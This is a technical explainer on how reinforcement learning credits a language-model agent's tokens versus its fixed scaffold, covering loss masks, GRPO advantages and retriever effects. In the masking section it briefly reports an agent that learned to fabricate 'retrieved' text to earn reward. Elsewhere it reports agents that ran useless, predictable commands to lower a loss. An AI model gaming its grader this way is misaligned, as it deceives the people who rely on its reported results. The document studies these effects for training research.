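# Gradient credit and outcome credit when reinforcement learning trains a model inside a scaffold

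## The trained model, the fixed scaffold and the graded outcome

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by running a large language model in a loop with ordinary software. The software gives the model instructions as text, runs the searches or commands that the model writes, feeds the results back as more text, and ends the attempt. Developers can improve such an agent with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

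Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, but usually leaves the surrounding software as its developers wrote it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes this as the typical arrangement for coding agents. The grade, however, measures what the weights and the software achieved together.

The surrounding software, called the scaffold, is everything in the agent except the model weights, including prompts, tool interfaces, retrieval, memory handling, control flow and stopping rules. Many papers call it the "harness" instead. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and formats the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many products use "harness" for both. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat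 and colleagues, 2026) treats the words as equivalent, which is convenient for questions about training because updating the weights changes neither layer.

### One attempt, from prompt to grade

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer factual questions with the help of a search engine. Their agent is small and no longer new, but its scaffold is short enough to describe completely. One attempt that they print, by a trained model of about seven billion weights, goes like this:

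1. The scaffold inserts a question into a prompt template: "Whose death dramatized in a stage play helped end the death penalty in Australia?" The template contains instructions to reason first, to put any search query between a pair of search tags, and to put the final answer between answer tags.
2. The model writes a line about what it needs to find, then a query that simply repeats the question. The closing search tag interrupts the writing.
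3. Code in the scaffold cuts out the query and passes it to a retriever, a program that finds the passages closest to a query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. By default the retriever returns three passages, and the scaffold pastes them into the running text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, writes that it has found the answer, and puts "Ronald Ryan" between answer tags. The attempt ends there.
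5. A grader compares "Ronald Ryan" with the reference answer, letter for letter. They match, so the attempt scores 1. A mismatch would have scored 0.

The passage about Ryan is labeled "Doc 3". The labels presumably follow the retriever's ranking, in which case a scaffold set to return one passage would not have shown it to the model. The excerpt that Jin and colleagues print describes protests over Ryan's hanging but doesn't mention a play, so the model either made that connection itself or guessed it, and the grade is 1 in both cases.

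This attempt did not trigger two other parts of the scaffold. One appends the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." when the model produces neither a query nor an answer. A researcher wrote these words, though they read like the model's own thought. The other limits each attempt to four actions, even though the prompt template includes the line "You can search as many times as you want."

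| Part | What it is in this agent | Who made it | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model | The Qwen team, through earlier training | Yes |
| Prompt template | Fixed instructions with a slot for the question | The researchers | No |
| Parser | Code that finds the tags and cuts out the query | The researchers | No |
| Retriever | E5, a separate neural network | Another research group | No |
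| Document store | Wikipedia as of 2018 | Wikipedia's editors | No |
| Correction message | The "rethink" sentence | The researchers | No |
| Stopping rule | An answer, or four actions | The researchers | No |
| Grader (outside the scaffold) | Exact match with a reference answer | The researchers, with answers from public question sets | No |

The retriever, E5, also has weights, but it is part of the scaffold because those weights stay frozen throughout training. "Model weights" means the weights of the model being trained.

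It is more debatable whether the grader is part of the agent. Hebbar and colleagues include it, but keeping it separate seems cleaner because it is used only in training. In ordinary use, a search agent answers questions for which nobody has a reference answer. The grader can also make its own errors. In another attempt, Jin and colleagues asked the model for the title of Weezer's debut album. The retriever returned a passage that described the album as self-titled and often known as "The Blue Album". The model answered "Weezer", the reference answer was "The Blue Album", and the attempt scored 0. Jin and colleagues present this as a case of poor decomposition and misleading passages, but the more likely cause is that the grader accepts only one of the album's two names.

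### How a grade becomes a change in the weights

Four terms cover what happens next.

The **policy** is the trained model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. After "Ronald", a good policy for this question gives "Ryan" a high probability. Some writers use the word more broadly, such as Hugging Face, which counts an agent's behaviour as partly a product of its scaffold. In the narrow sense, the weights define the policy, and the scaffold determines which texts it has to continue.

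A **trajectory**, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt. In the Ryan example, it is a single sequence in which the prompt and passages from the scaffold alternate with the model's reasoning, query and answer.

An **outcome reward** is a score that the grader gives once, at the end of a trajectory, for the result. The grader in *Search-R1*, for example, gives nothing for a well-chosen query or a sound inference along the way. What counts as the result depends on the task. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

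A **gradient update** turns the reward into new weights. For any token that the model wrote, calculus gives the rate at which a small change in each weight would raise that token's probability (strictly, the logarithm of the probability). The list of all these rates is the gradient. The training algorithm adds the gradients up over the model's tokens, multiplies the total by a number for how well the attempt went, and moves the weights a small step that way. In its plainest form:

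θ′ = θ + η · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights before the update and θ′ for the weights after it, yₜ is a token the model wrote, cₜ is all the text before that token, and π is the policy. The step size η is tiny; Jin and colleagues used one millionth over 500 training steps. The advantage A measures how much better the attempt did than a baseline, which some algorithms set to the average score of several attempts at the same question. If the agent averages 0.4 on the Ryan question, an attempt that scores 1 has an advantage of 0.6, and every token the model wrote in it becomes somewhat more probable in its context. An attempt that scores 0 has an advantage of −0.4, and its tokens become less probable. A loss mask leaves the prompt and the passages out of the sum because the model did not write them.

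Algorithms used in practice add safeguards to this formula, such as a limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, but they still update only θ.

### A function of two things, an update to one

Training aims to raise the average reward. With h for the scaffold, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, write that average as

J(θ, h) = E[ R(x, τ) ],  x ∼ D,  τ ∼ (θ, h)

The agent's expected reward, J(θ, h), is the average score over many runs. In each run, a question x is drawn from a collection D, the model with weights θ works on it inside scaffold h, and the grader R scores the recorded trajectory τ. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for agents that repair software. Neither group writes J(θ), because weights without a scaffold produce no trajectory to grade.

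Some invented numbers show how the two arguments combine. Suppose the scaffold fetches a passage with the answer for 60% of questions, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time with such a passage and 10% of the time from memory without one. Then J = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If training raises the 80% to 90%, J rises to 0.58. If an engineer instead swaps the retriever and raises the 60% to 90%, J rises to 0.73 with the weights unchanged. The gain from better reading also depends on the scaffold. With the original retriever, each percentage point added to the 80% raises J by only 0.6 of a point, because the model gets a useful passage for only 60% of questions.

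The reward therefore depends on both the weights θ and the scaffold h, but the update changes only θ. Following the gradient with respect to θ is the right way to improve the weights for this particular scaffold, but it does not correct faults in h. Chen and colleagues give the example of a parser that rejects valid tool calls. Training may teach the model to work around the parser, but it does not repair it. Conversely, a scaffold with flawless tools will not stop a model from choosing a useless command or misreading a failed test.

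Kim and colleagues' starting scaffold for a search agent ends an attempt after two turns by the model and returns one passage per search. In one attempt they print, the model was asked where Octavie Coudreau's husband was born. Its first search returned his name, Henri Coudreau, but not his birthplace. The model then sensibly searched for "Henri Coudreau birthplace", but that search used up its second turn. The attempt ended with no answer to extract, and the grader gave it 0.

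### Gradient credit and outcome credit

The question "Who gets the credit?" can mean two things here. The names used for them below are descriptive and are not established terms in the literature.

*Gradient credit* is the upward or downward push that a reward gives to the probability of each token the model generated. The training algorithm computes a definite value for each of these tokens in every attempt, and no other tokens can receive gradient credit.

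*Outcome credit* is the share of a result that is due to each component, trained or fixed. The retriever, the prompt, the turn limit and the weights can each have some. Training algorithms of the kind described above do not compute it, and a single trajectory is generally not enough to determine it.

In the Ryan attempt, all the gradient credit goes to the model's reasoning, query and answer. The retriever gets none, although it supplied the passage. Its outcome credit depends on what would have happened without it. The search added nothing if the model would have answered "Ronald Ryan" from memory, but it was decisive if the model would have guessed another name. Finding out requires running the same weights without the retriever, or with a different one, and comparing the scores. The result may also depend on the replacement, since a retriever that scores much better than no retriever may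 still score worse than another one.

Gradient credit and outcome credit can also conflict. In the Coudreau attempt, the turn limit was a major reason for the score of zero. If other attempts at the same question had scored better, perhaps because the model guessed the town, an update of the kind given above would make the second query less probable and leave the turn limit unchanged. The training method that Kim and colleagues used learns only from successful attempts, so it would have discarded this one. That would avoid penalizing the query, but the turn limit would still be unchanged. Gradient credit can vanish even when the result is good. If the agent always answers a question correctly, the advantage is zero and those attempts don't raise or lower any token's probability.

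Research on "credit assignment" mostly concerns a related problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes it as working out which token, reasoning step, tool call, memory operation or agent caused an outcome when the only feedback is a final score. Those are mainly events within a trajectory, whereas outcome credit as defined above also covers the persistent parts of the agent, including code that training never updates. Zhang's warning still applies to outcome credit. How well a step predicts success, how plausible it looks and how much it actually contributed are different quantities, and one number labelled "credit" should not stand for all of them.

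The distinction also matters outside training, because people routinely credit an agent's results to its model. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes developers who change a scaffold, see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why. A score that rises after training is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have become better at finding facts or better at working with a four-action budget and a 2018 encyclopedia.

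Safety tests have the same problem. If testers find that the search agent never gathers dangerous information, that finding applies to those weights with that document store and that budget. If the same weights are connected to the live web and allowed two hundred actions, they form a different agent, which the earlier test didn't cover.

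## Why the gradient reaches only the model's own tokens

Only the model's own tokens can receive gradient credit. This follows from the gradient of the expected reward J(θ, h) with respect to the weights θ, with the scaffold h held fixed.

### The derivation

Take one question x and one complete trajectory τ. Some of its text comes from the model and some from the scaffold, so its probability is a product of two kinds of factor. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a method for training search agents, write such a product. In notation close to that of the previous section it is

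P(τ | x; θ, h) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | cₜ; θ) × ∏ₖ S(oₖ | dₖ; h)

The first product runs over the tokens yₜ that the model wrote, each preceded by the text cₜ. The second runs over the pieces of text oₖ that the scaffold inserted, and S is the probability that scaffold h inserts that piece after the text dₖ. If a retriever always returns the same passages for the same query, S is 1. If it times out on a tenth of all calls, S is 0.9 for the passages and 0.1 for the error message. The derivation covers both cases. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) also allows for both in its formal model of an agent, where appending a token to the text has one possible result but a tool call can have several.

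Suppose the model writes a certain query with probability 0.5, the unreliable retriever returns its passages with probability 0.9, and the model then writes a certain answer with probability 0.8. This trajectory has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums:

log P(τ | x; θ, h) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | cₜ; θ) + Σₖ log S(oₖ | dₖ; h)

The next step is to differentiate with respect to θ. S does not contain θ, so every term in the second sum has a derivative of zero:

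∇ log P(τ | x; θ, h) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ; θ)

In the small example, the 0.5 and the 0.8 move when the weights move, and the 0.9 doesn't.

For a given query, the probability that the retriever returns a given passage is the same whichever weights wrote the query. Changing θ does change which passages appear over many attempts, because new weights write different queries. But τ is one particular text, and if the new weights write its query less often, that change appears in the π factors for the query's tokens. This argument requires a scaffold that contains no θ of its own, so text that the model writes and the scaffold stores for later is a harder case.

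What remains is to get from the probability of a trajectory to the average reward. For one question, J is the sum over all possible trajectories of P(τ) times R(x, τ). Only P contains θ, and the chain rule gives ∇P = P ∇ log P. Therefore

∇J(θ, h) = Σ P(τ) R(x, τ) ∇ log P(τ) = E[ R(x, τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ; θ) ],  τ ∼ (θ, h)

A training program can estimate this average by running the agent many times. It needs samples of what the search engine returns, but it doesn't need a formula for the search engine. This matters because a search is not a differentiable operation, as Jin and colleagues point out, so the program cannot compute a gradient through it.

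The update in the previous section had an advantage A where this formula has the reward R. The difference is a baseline b, subtracted from every reward. The probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1, so the subtraction changes the average update by b · Σ ∇P = b · ∇1 = 0. It only makes the estimate less noisy. (This holds if b does not depend on the attempt in question. A group average that includes the attempt itself makes the average update slightly smaller, but leaves its direction alone.)

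### Where the scaffold remains

The scaffold's own terms are gone, but ∇J is still a function of h.

Every context cₜ after the first search contains text that the scaffold added. The gradient for the token "Ryan" after a passage about Ronald Ryan differs from the gradient for "Ryan" after the question alone.

The scaffold also affects which trajectories occur. Kim and colleagues' starting scaffold limits each attempt to two turns, so there is no third turn for an update to reinforce.

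The reward also depends on the scaffold, because an identical query can lead to a score of 1 with one retriever and 0 with another. This dependence can reverse the direction of an update, even in a model with a single weight.

### A retriever that reverses the update

Suppose the model makes one decision, to search or to answer directly. It searches with probability p = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ) is the standard function for turning any number into a probability. If it searches, the agent answers correctly with probability q, which depends entirely on the retriever. If it answers directly, it is right with probability c. The expected reward is

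J = pq + (1 − p)c

The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(q − c)

Let p = 0.5 and c = 0.4. With a good retriever, q = 0.8, so the gradient is 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.10 and training makes the model search more. If the retriever is poor and q = 0.2, the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05 and training makes the model search less. Only the frozen retriever differs between the two cases; the weight, the model's choices and the training algorithm are the same.

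The policy-gradient formula gives the same numbers. Each successful search contributes 1 − p = +0.5 to the sum, the derivative of log p, and each successful direct answer contributes −p = −0.5. With the good retriever, 100 attempts produce on average 40 successful searches and 20 successful direct answers, so the average contribution is (40 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5)/100 = +0.10. With the poor retriever, there are 10 successful searches and still 20 successful direct answers, which gives −0.05. The retriever has no term of its own in the sum and affects it only by changing how many searches succeed.

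The derivative of J with respect to the retriever's quality, dJ/dq, equals p, which is +0.5 here. Replacing the poor retriever with the good one would immediately raise J from 0.3 to 0.6, but training doesn't use this derivative because q is not a weight. With the poor retriever, training instead pushes p towards 0, which raises J from 0.3 towards 0.4, the score for never searching.

That is the correct change to the weights, but it makes improvements to the retriever harder to detect, because dJ/dq equals p and shrinks with it. Once p is 0.05, installing the good retriever raises J only from 0.39 to 0.42, and an engineer who runs that test could easily conclude that the retriever hardly matters. Further training with the good retriever would raise p again, but slowly at first, since the gradient is now 0.019, whereas it would have been 0.10 at the start.

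Jin and colleagues found that their seven-billion-parameter model called the search engine more often as training went on. The formula predicts this increase when searching leads to higher reward than answering from memory, although their agent chooses among far more than two actions.

### How the loss mask works

In the derivation the scaffold's terms vanish without any help. In software they do not, and the reason is how the software computes probabilities.

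After an attempt, the training program feeds the whole trajectory through the model in a single pass. That pass gives a probability for every token in the sequence, including the tokens of a retrieved passage, because a language model can assign a probability to any text. Nothing in the numbers reveals which tokens the model chose and which it merely received. The program therefore needs a list with one entry per token, the loss mask, with mₜ = 1 for the model's tokens and mₜ = 0 for everything else. The update becomes

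θ′ = θ + η · A · Σₜ mₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | cₜ; θ)

where the sum now runs over all positions in the sequence. For the Ronald Ryan attempt from the previous section, the derivation implies this mask:

| Segment | Who wrote it | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template and question | The researchers and the question set | 0 |
| First line of reasoning and the search query, with their tags | The model | 1 |
| Retrieved passages and the tags around them | The scaffold | 0 |
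| Second line of reasoning and the answer, with their tags | The model | 1 |
| "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." (had it appeared) | The scaffold | 0 |

The correction sentence in the last row is easy to mask incorrectly. Jin and colleagues define the mask as 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for retrieved tokens, but this sentence was neither generated by the model nor retrieved. The derivation implies a mask of 0, as for the retrieved passages, even though the sentence sounds like the model.

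The safest time to build the mask is during the attempt, when the program still has a record of where each piece of text came from. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trains agents on several attempts per task, does this and stores the mask next to the tokens. A program can instead look for the tags around retrieved text afterwards, but a model can write those tags too. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent, meant to look up facts in a database of linked entities, that learned under one training algorithm to fabricate "retrieved" content in the expected format and earn reward with it. A mask based on tags would give this fabricated text a 0 even though the model wrote it. The text would then help earn the reward, but no update could penalize it.

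Training programs apply the mask in more places than the formula above shows. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, multiplies the mask by a second one that covers padding and cut-off text. It applies the combined mask to the loss and to the ratio between a token's probability under the new weights and under the old ones. Jin and colleagues also apply their mask to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and divide the total by the number of unmasked tokens so that a long masked passage does not dilute the update. How an algorithm spreads the reward over the unmasked tokens is a separate choice.

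The masked passage stays in the context, so the model still reads it when writing "Ronald Ryan", and the update makes that answer more likely given the passage.

### What goes wrong without it

Leaving out the mask adds a term to the update:

A · Σₖ ∇ log π(oₖ | dₖ; θ)

The extra term is the scaffold's sum from the derivation, except that it uses π, the probability that the model would have written the passage itself, instead of S, the probability that the retriever returns it. S is the correct factor, and it has no gradient.

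In a successful attempt, A is positive and the extra term teaches the model to produce the passage from memory. *ReToolSQL* argues that training on the rows a database returns would reward the model for memorizing the database instead of learning how to inspect one, and gives this as a reason for its mask. In a failed attempt, A is negative and the update makes genuine text less probable. If the passages were unrelated to success, these updates would cancel on average and leave only noise. In a search agent, good passages and right answers tend to occur together, so the updates don't cancel, and the model drifts towards reciting whatever text usually accompanies a good score.

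The noise can be severe. *Selective Rollout* reports large spikes in the size of the gradient when the environment returns unexpected text. This makes sense because the gradient of log π tends to be largest for low-probability tokens. A model mostly writes tokens it gave a high probability, but an error trace or a table row may contain many tokens it gave almost none.

A mask can also cover too much by hiding some of the policy's own tokens. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), on agents that divide a task among several roles, shows that the missing terms bias the update unless they are uncorrelated with the advantage, so such a mask changes what training optimizes. In the one-weight model, if a faulty mask hid the decision to answer directly but kept the decision to search, raw rewards would give a gradient of p(1 − p)q. With the poor retriever, that is +0.05 where the correct value is −0.05, so the model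 would learn to search more even though this retriever makes it perform worse.

### How much the mask is worth

In 2025, Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training the same two base models with and without it. They used PPO, a common training algorithm that estimates its baseline with a second network, and measured the share of exactly matching answers on seven question sets.

| Model | Average with mask | Average without mask | Same model trained without a search engine |
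|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.276 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.303 | 0.262 | 0.229 |

For a rough sense of scale, the last column shows results from the paper's main comparison for the same models trained by reinforcement learning to reason and answer without searching. Search raises the larger model's score by 15.5 points with the mask and 6.7 points without it, so training without the mask still works but loses more than half of the benefit of search. The proportion is about the same for the smaller model.

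Jin and colleagues call the advantage of masking consistent. The larger model did better with the mask on all seven datasets, but the smaller model did slightly better without it on two, MuSiQue (0.053 against 0.049) and Bamboogle (0.104 against 0.088). Both require several steps of reasoning, and the smaller model did badly on them with or without the mask. The comparison also uses only one algorithm and reports one score per setting, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. I trust the direction of the result, which the derivation also predicts, more than its size.

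Most papers on newer search agents treat the mask as standard. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it almost word for word as Jin and colleagues did, and Tao and colleagues also leave tool output out of the loss. The experiments of 2026 instead test whether a model should learn to predict the inserted text, separately from the reward.

### Learning from inserted text without rewarding it

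Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They kept the usual masked update, in the form of GRPO, an algorithm that uses the average score of several attempts as its baseline. To this they added a second loss on the terminal's output:

L = L_GRPO(model's tokens) + λ · L_prediction(terminal output)

The second loss is ordinary next-token prediction. It is not multiplied by the advantage, so output from a failed attempt counts as much as output from a successful one. Simply dropping the mask would instead train the model to make real terminal output less probable when an attempt went badly. With the second loss, the terminal's output still gets no gradient credit, because the reward neither raises nor lowers its probability.

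On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of 89 terminal tasks, the success rate rose from 2.70% with GRPO alone to 5.17% for a model with eight billion weights, and from 5.17% to 10.79% for one with fourteen billion. With five attempts per task, the first gain is from 12 to 23 successes out of 445 attempts. A third model, already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, went from 7.64% to 7.87%, or one more success, although it improved by almost ten points on held-out tasks from the training collection.

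Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted terminal output in attempts by another, stronger model. GRPO alone made the agents better at using terminal output to complete their tasks, but barely changed how well they predicted it. The mask therefore had the effect expected from the derivation. With the added loss, the eight-billion-weight model's prediction error on the held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07.

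Values of the weight λ from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, 0.1 brought no further improvement or did harm, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into commands whose output was predictable and useless. An agent partly determines what its terminal prints, so it can lower the prediction loss by running such commands. Two other methods are more selective about what the model has to predict. *Model What Matters* (2026) selects and weights the targets, and *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the standard loss with one that puts less pressure on improbable tokens and drops tokens the model already predicts confidently.

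Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate recorded trajectories, and they normally mask the environment's text at that stage too. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing that mask. They trained models to imitate 50,000 terminal trajectories with and without it, then ran the same GRPO training, with no prediction loss, from both starting points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the four-billion-weight model succeeded in 7.2% of attempts if it had also learned to predict terminal output, against 5.6% if it had not. The eight-billion-weight model did slightly worse on single attempts if it had learned to predict terminal output, 11.0% against 12.3%, but had a better chance of solving a task at least once in 16 attempts, 27.0% against 23.6%.

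They also tried the combined loss from *ECHO*, but their results were less encouraging than those *ECHO* reported. Compared with plain GRPO from the same starting point, the combined loss changed the single-attempt success rate by +0.3 and −1.3 points for the smaller model and by −2.7 and +0.4 points for the larger one. At all four starting points, the models had already been trained to imitate terminal trajectories. Together with the near-zero gain for the demonstration-trained model, this suggests that predicting terminal output helps most when a model has little experience with terminals, though neither group tested this directly.

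None of this contradicts the case for masking, because these experiments, unlike Jin and colleagues' unmasked run, did not multiply the passages' gradient by the advantage.

### What masking leaves in place

A mask stops the model from learning to write the scaffold's text, but the scaffold still affects both the result and the update. In the one-weight model, the retriever contributes no term to the gradient, so there is nothing to mask. The retriever still determines whether the model learns to search or to stop searching.

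Jin and colleagues trained the seven-billion-weight model with one, three or five passages per search, and the average scores were 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400. With five passages, the training reward climbed fastest during the first 200 steps, then declined and became unstable. They hypothesize that one passage too often misses the needed fact, while five bring in irrelevant text that may discourage the model from relying on what it retrieves. Such discouragement would be an example of the sign reversal in a real agent. The scores cannot confirm it, because the number of passages affects both how well an agent answers and what its weights learn, and the experiment does not separate the two.

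Some parts of a scaffold affect an attempt without adding any text to the trajectory, so there is nothing to mask. The turn limit in the Coudreau attempt, for example, determined where the attempt ended.

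## How one final reward is divided among the model's actions

The update formula multiplies the gradient of every unmasked token by an advantage A, but doesn't specify how to compute A. The usual method for agents is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the dominant baseline. GRPO computes its reward baseline from a group of attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses.

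### A group of eight attempts

The agent attempts one task G times, with the same weights and the same scaffold, and the grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token that the model wrote in attempt i gets the same advantage Aᵢ.

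Suppose six of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and two fail and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.577, and each failure has one of −0.75/0.433 = −1.732. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Strength of the update |
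|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.646 | −0.378 | 0.331 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | +0.577 | −1.732 | 0.433 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column comes from an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). When each attempt scores 0 or 1, the update for one task equals the standard deviation of the scores times the difference between the average gradient of the successful attempts and that of the failed ones. The standard deviation is therefore also the strength of the learning signal.

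Giving all tokens in an attempt the same advantage is crude. *CLEANER* (2026) points out that if the model writes a broken tool call, corrects it and then succeeds, the broken call and the correction get the same positive credit. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an early tool error derails an attempt and GRPO penalizes the sound reasoning that came before the error. *OpenSearch-VL* therefore drops the tokens after a fatal error from the update and limits the penalty on the earlier ones. The problem grows with the length of the attempt. Zhang cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, and all of those tokens would share one advantage.

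Uniform credit still works because its errors tend to cancel over many groups of attempts. A useful query appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training raises its probability more than it lowers it. For a harmless but useless query, the increases and decreases tend to balance. The updates are noisy, however, so an agent with long attempts needs many of them before training reliably favors the useful queries.

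### What the baseline cancels

All attempts in a group run in the same scaffold, so help that raises every reward equally raises the group's mean by the same amount, and subtracting the mean from each reward cancels that increase.

Tao and colleagues, for example, include a small bonus for a well-formed answer in the reward for their search agent. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the model never formats its answers properly, and an engineer then changes the scaffold to format them. In the group of eight, the scores rise from 1 and 0 to 1.1 and 0.1, the mean rises from 0.75 to 0.85, and the advantages stay at +0.577 and −1.732. The expected reward J rises by 0.1, but all the outcome credit for that rise belongs to the scaffold and none of it appears as gradient credit.

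When the only scores are 0 and 1, help from the scaffold usually changes the mix of outcomes. Suppose a better retriever raises the number of successes in a group from four to six out of eight. The advantage of a success falls from +1 to +0.577, and that of a failure falls from −1 to −1.732. A successful query therefore gets less credit per token with the better retriever, because successes are more common in the group. The retriever caused the difference between the two groups, but GRPO doesn't measure that difference because it compares attempts only within a group.

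### Tasks that give no signal

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the name "zero-variance prompts" for such tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of size G is unanimous with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

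*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this formula and reports a training run in which 85% of the groups produced no gradient at the worst point. With groups of eight, a 2% success rate on every task would produce that share.

The success rate depends on the scaffold as well as on the weights. If a model solves a task 2% of the time with a poor search tool, only about 15% of its groups contain both successes and failures and so provide a learning signal. A better tool that raises the success rate to 30% increases that share to 94% without any change to the weights. If further improvements to the scaffold raise the success rate to 98%, the share falls back to 15%. The scaffold therefore affects which tasks the model can learn from. For instance, Kim and colleagues' two-turn limit would remove the signal from any question that takes three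 turns to answer and that the model can't guess.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, notes that the range of informative tasks shrinks as the model improves, and recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists remedies including DAPO, which detects unanimous groups and samples again, and a method that derives an advantage from how uncertain the model was about each token. Resampling helps when a task is hard but not when a turn limit or a broken tool makes success impossible. A training log that counts only the informative groups would hide that fault.

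### Random failures and failures tied to an action

Suppose a server crash caused one of the two failures in the group of eight, just before the model would have given the correct answer. Every token in that attempt gets −1.732. Without the crash, the group would have had seven successes, and the same tokens would have got +0.378.

Such accidents do more than add noise if they are more likely after one action than another. In the earlier one-weight model, which searches with probability 0.5 and succeeds 80% of the time with search and 40% without, the gradient towards searching was +0.10. If crashes spoil 10% of all attempts regardless of what the model does, the gradient falls to +0.09. The update is noisier but still favours searching. If only the search tool fails, searching loses some of its advantage over not searching. A 10% failure rate lowers the success rate of searching to 72% and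 the gradient to +0.08. At a 50% failure rate the gradient is zero, and above that the model learns to avoid searching. Avoiding search is sensible while the tool is unreliable, but harmful if the tool works properly after training.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested this by making tools randomly return an error message during training, then evaluating the agents with working tools. Low failure rates made little difference, but a 10% rate clearly lowered performance on all measures. The drop could come from noisier updates or from agents learning to avoid tools, and the final scores don't show which. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reported better results from starting with mild disturbances and increasing them only as the model learned to handle them. The model did as well or slightly better on standard tests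 and much better under imperfect conditions. The gradual schedule may explain the better results, but the two projects also used different kinds of noise.

### How tool calls end up with negative credit

Tool use can lose credit even when it works. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a common multi-turn version of GRPO that copies an attempt's reward to each of its turns before computing the mean and spread. An attempt with six turns therefore counts three times as much in both as an attempt with two.

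Suppose a model makes two attempts of four turns each, and one succeeds while the other fails. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The successful attempt contains 40 tokens of tool calls and the failed one contains 80, perhaps because the model wrote longer programs when it couldn't solve the task. The total credit on tool-call tokens is 40 × (+1) + 80 × (−1) = −40, which the algorithm then divides by the total number of tokens the model wrote.

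The paper proves the general condition for groups with both outcomes and scores of 0 and 1, when the attempts come from the current weights:

C_tool = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ Aᵢ = (Mσ/N) × (m̄⁺ − m̄⁻)

Here mᵢ is the number of tool tokens in attempt i, N is the total number of tokens the model wrote in the group, M is the number of turns, and σ is the standard deviation over turns. The averages m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the tool tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts. In the example they are 10 and 20, so the formula gives 8 × 0.5 × (10 − 20)/N = −40/N. Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so the total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than successful ones.

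This can happen even when most attempts succeed. In a group of eight with six four-turn successes of 40 tool tokens each and two four-turn failures of 80 each, the sum is 6 × 40 × 0.577 − 2 × 80 × 1.732, or about −139.

The researchers measured these quantities while training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 38.95% at step 200 and then fell to 26.64% at step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. After step 200, the gap between successful and failed attempts averaged −122 tool tokens per turn, five times the earlier gap. Tool credit was negative in 404 of the run's 500 training batches. The gap was also negative on three other problem sets, including one where the model answered 78% correctly.

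Even when the total is negative, calls in successful attempts still get positive credit, so not every tool call becomes less likely. The part of the credit that all tool tokens share affects whether the model begins a call, because a direct answer doesn't get it. This shared part has no average effect on how the model words a call it has already begun, because equal credit for whichever token comes next cancels on average, by the baseline argument in the previous section.

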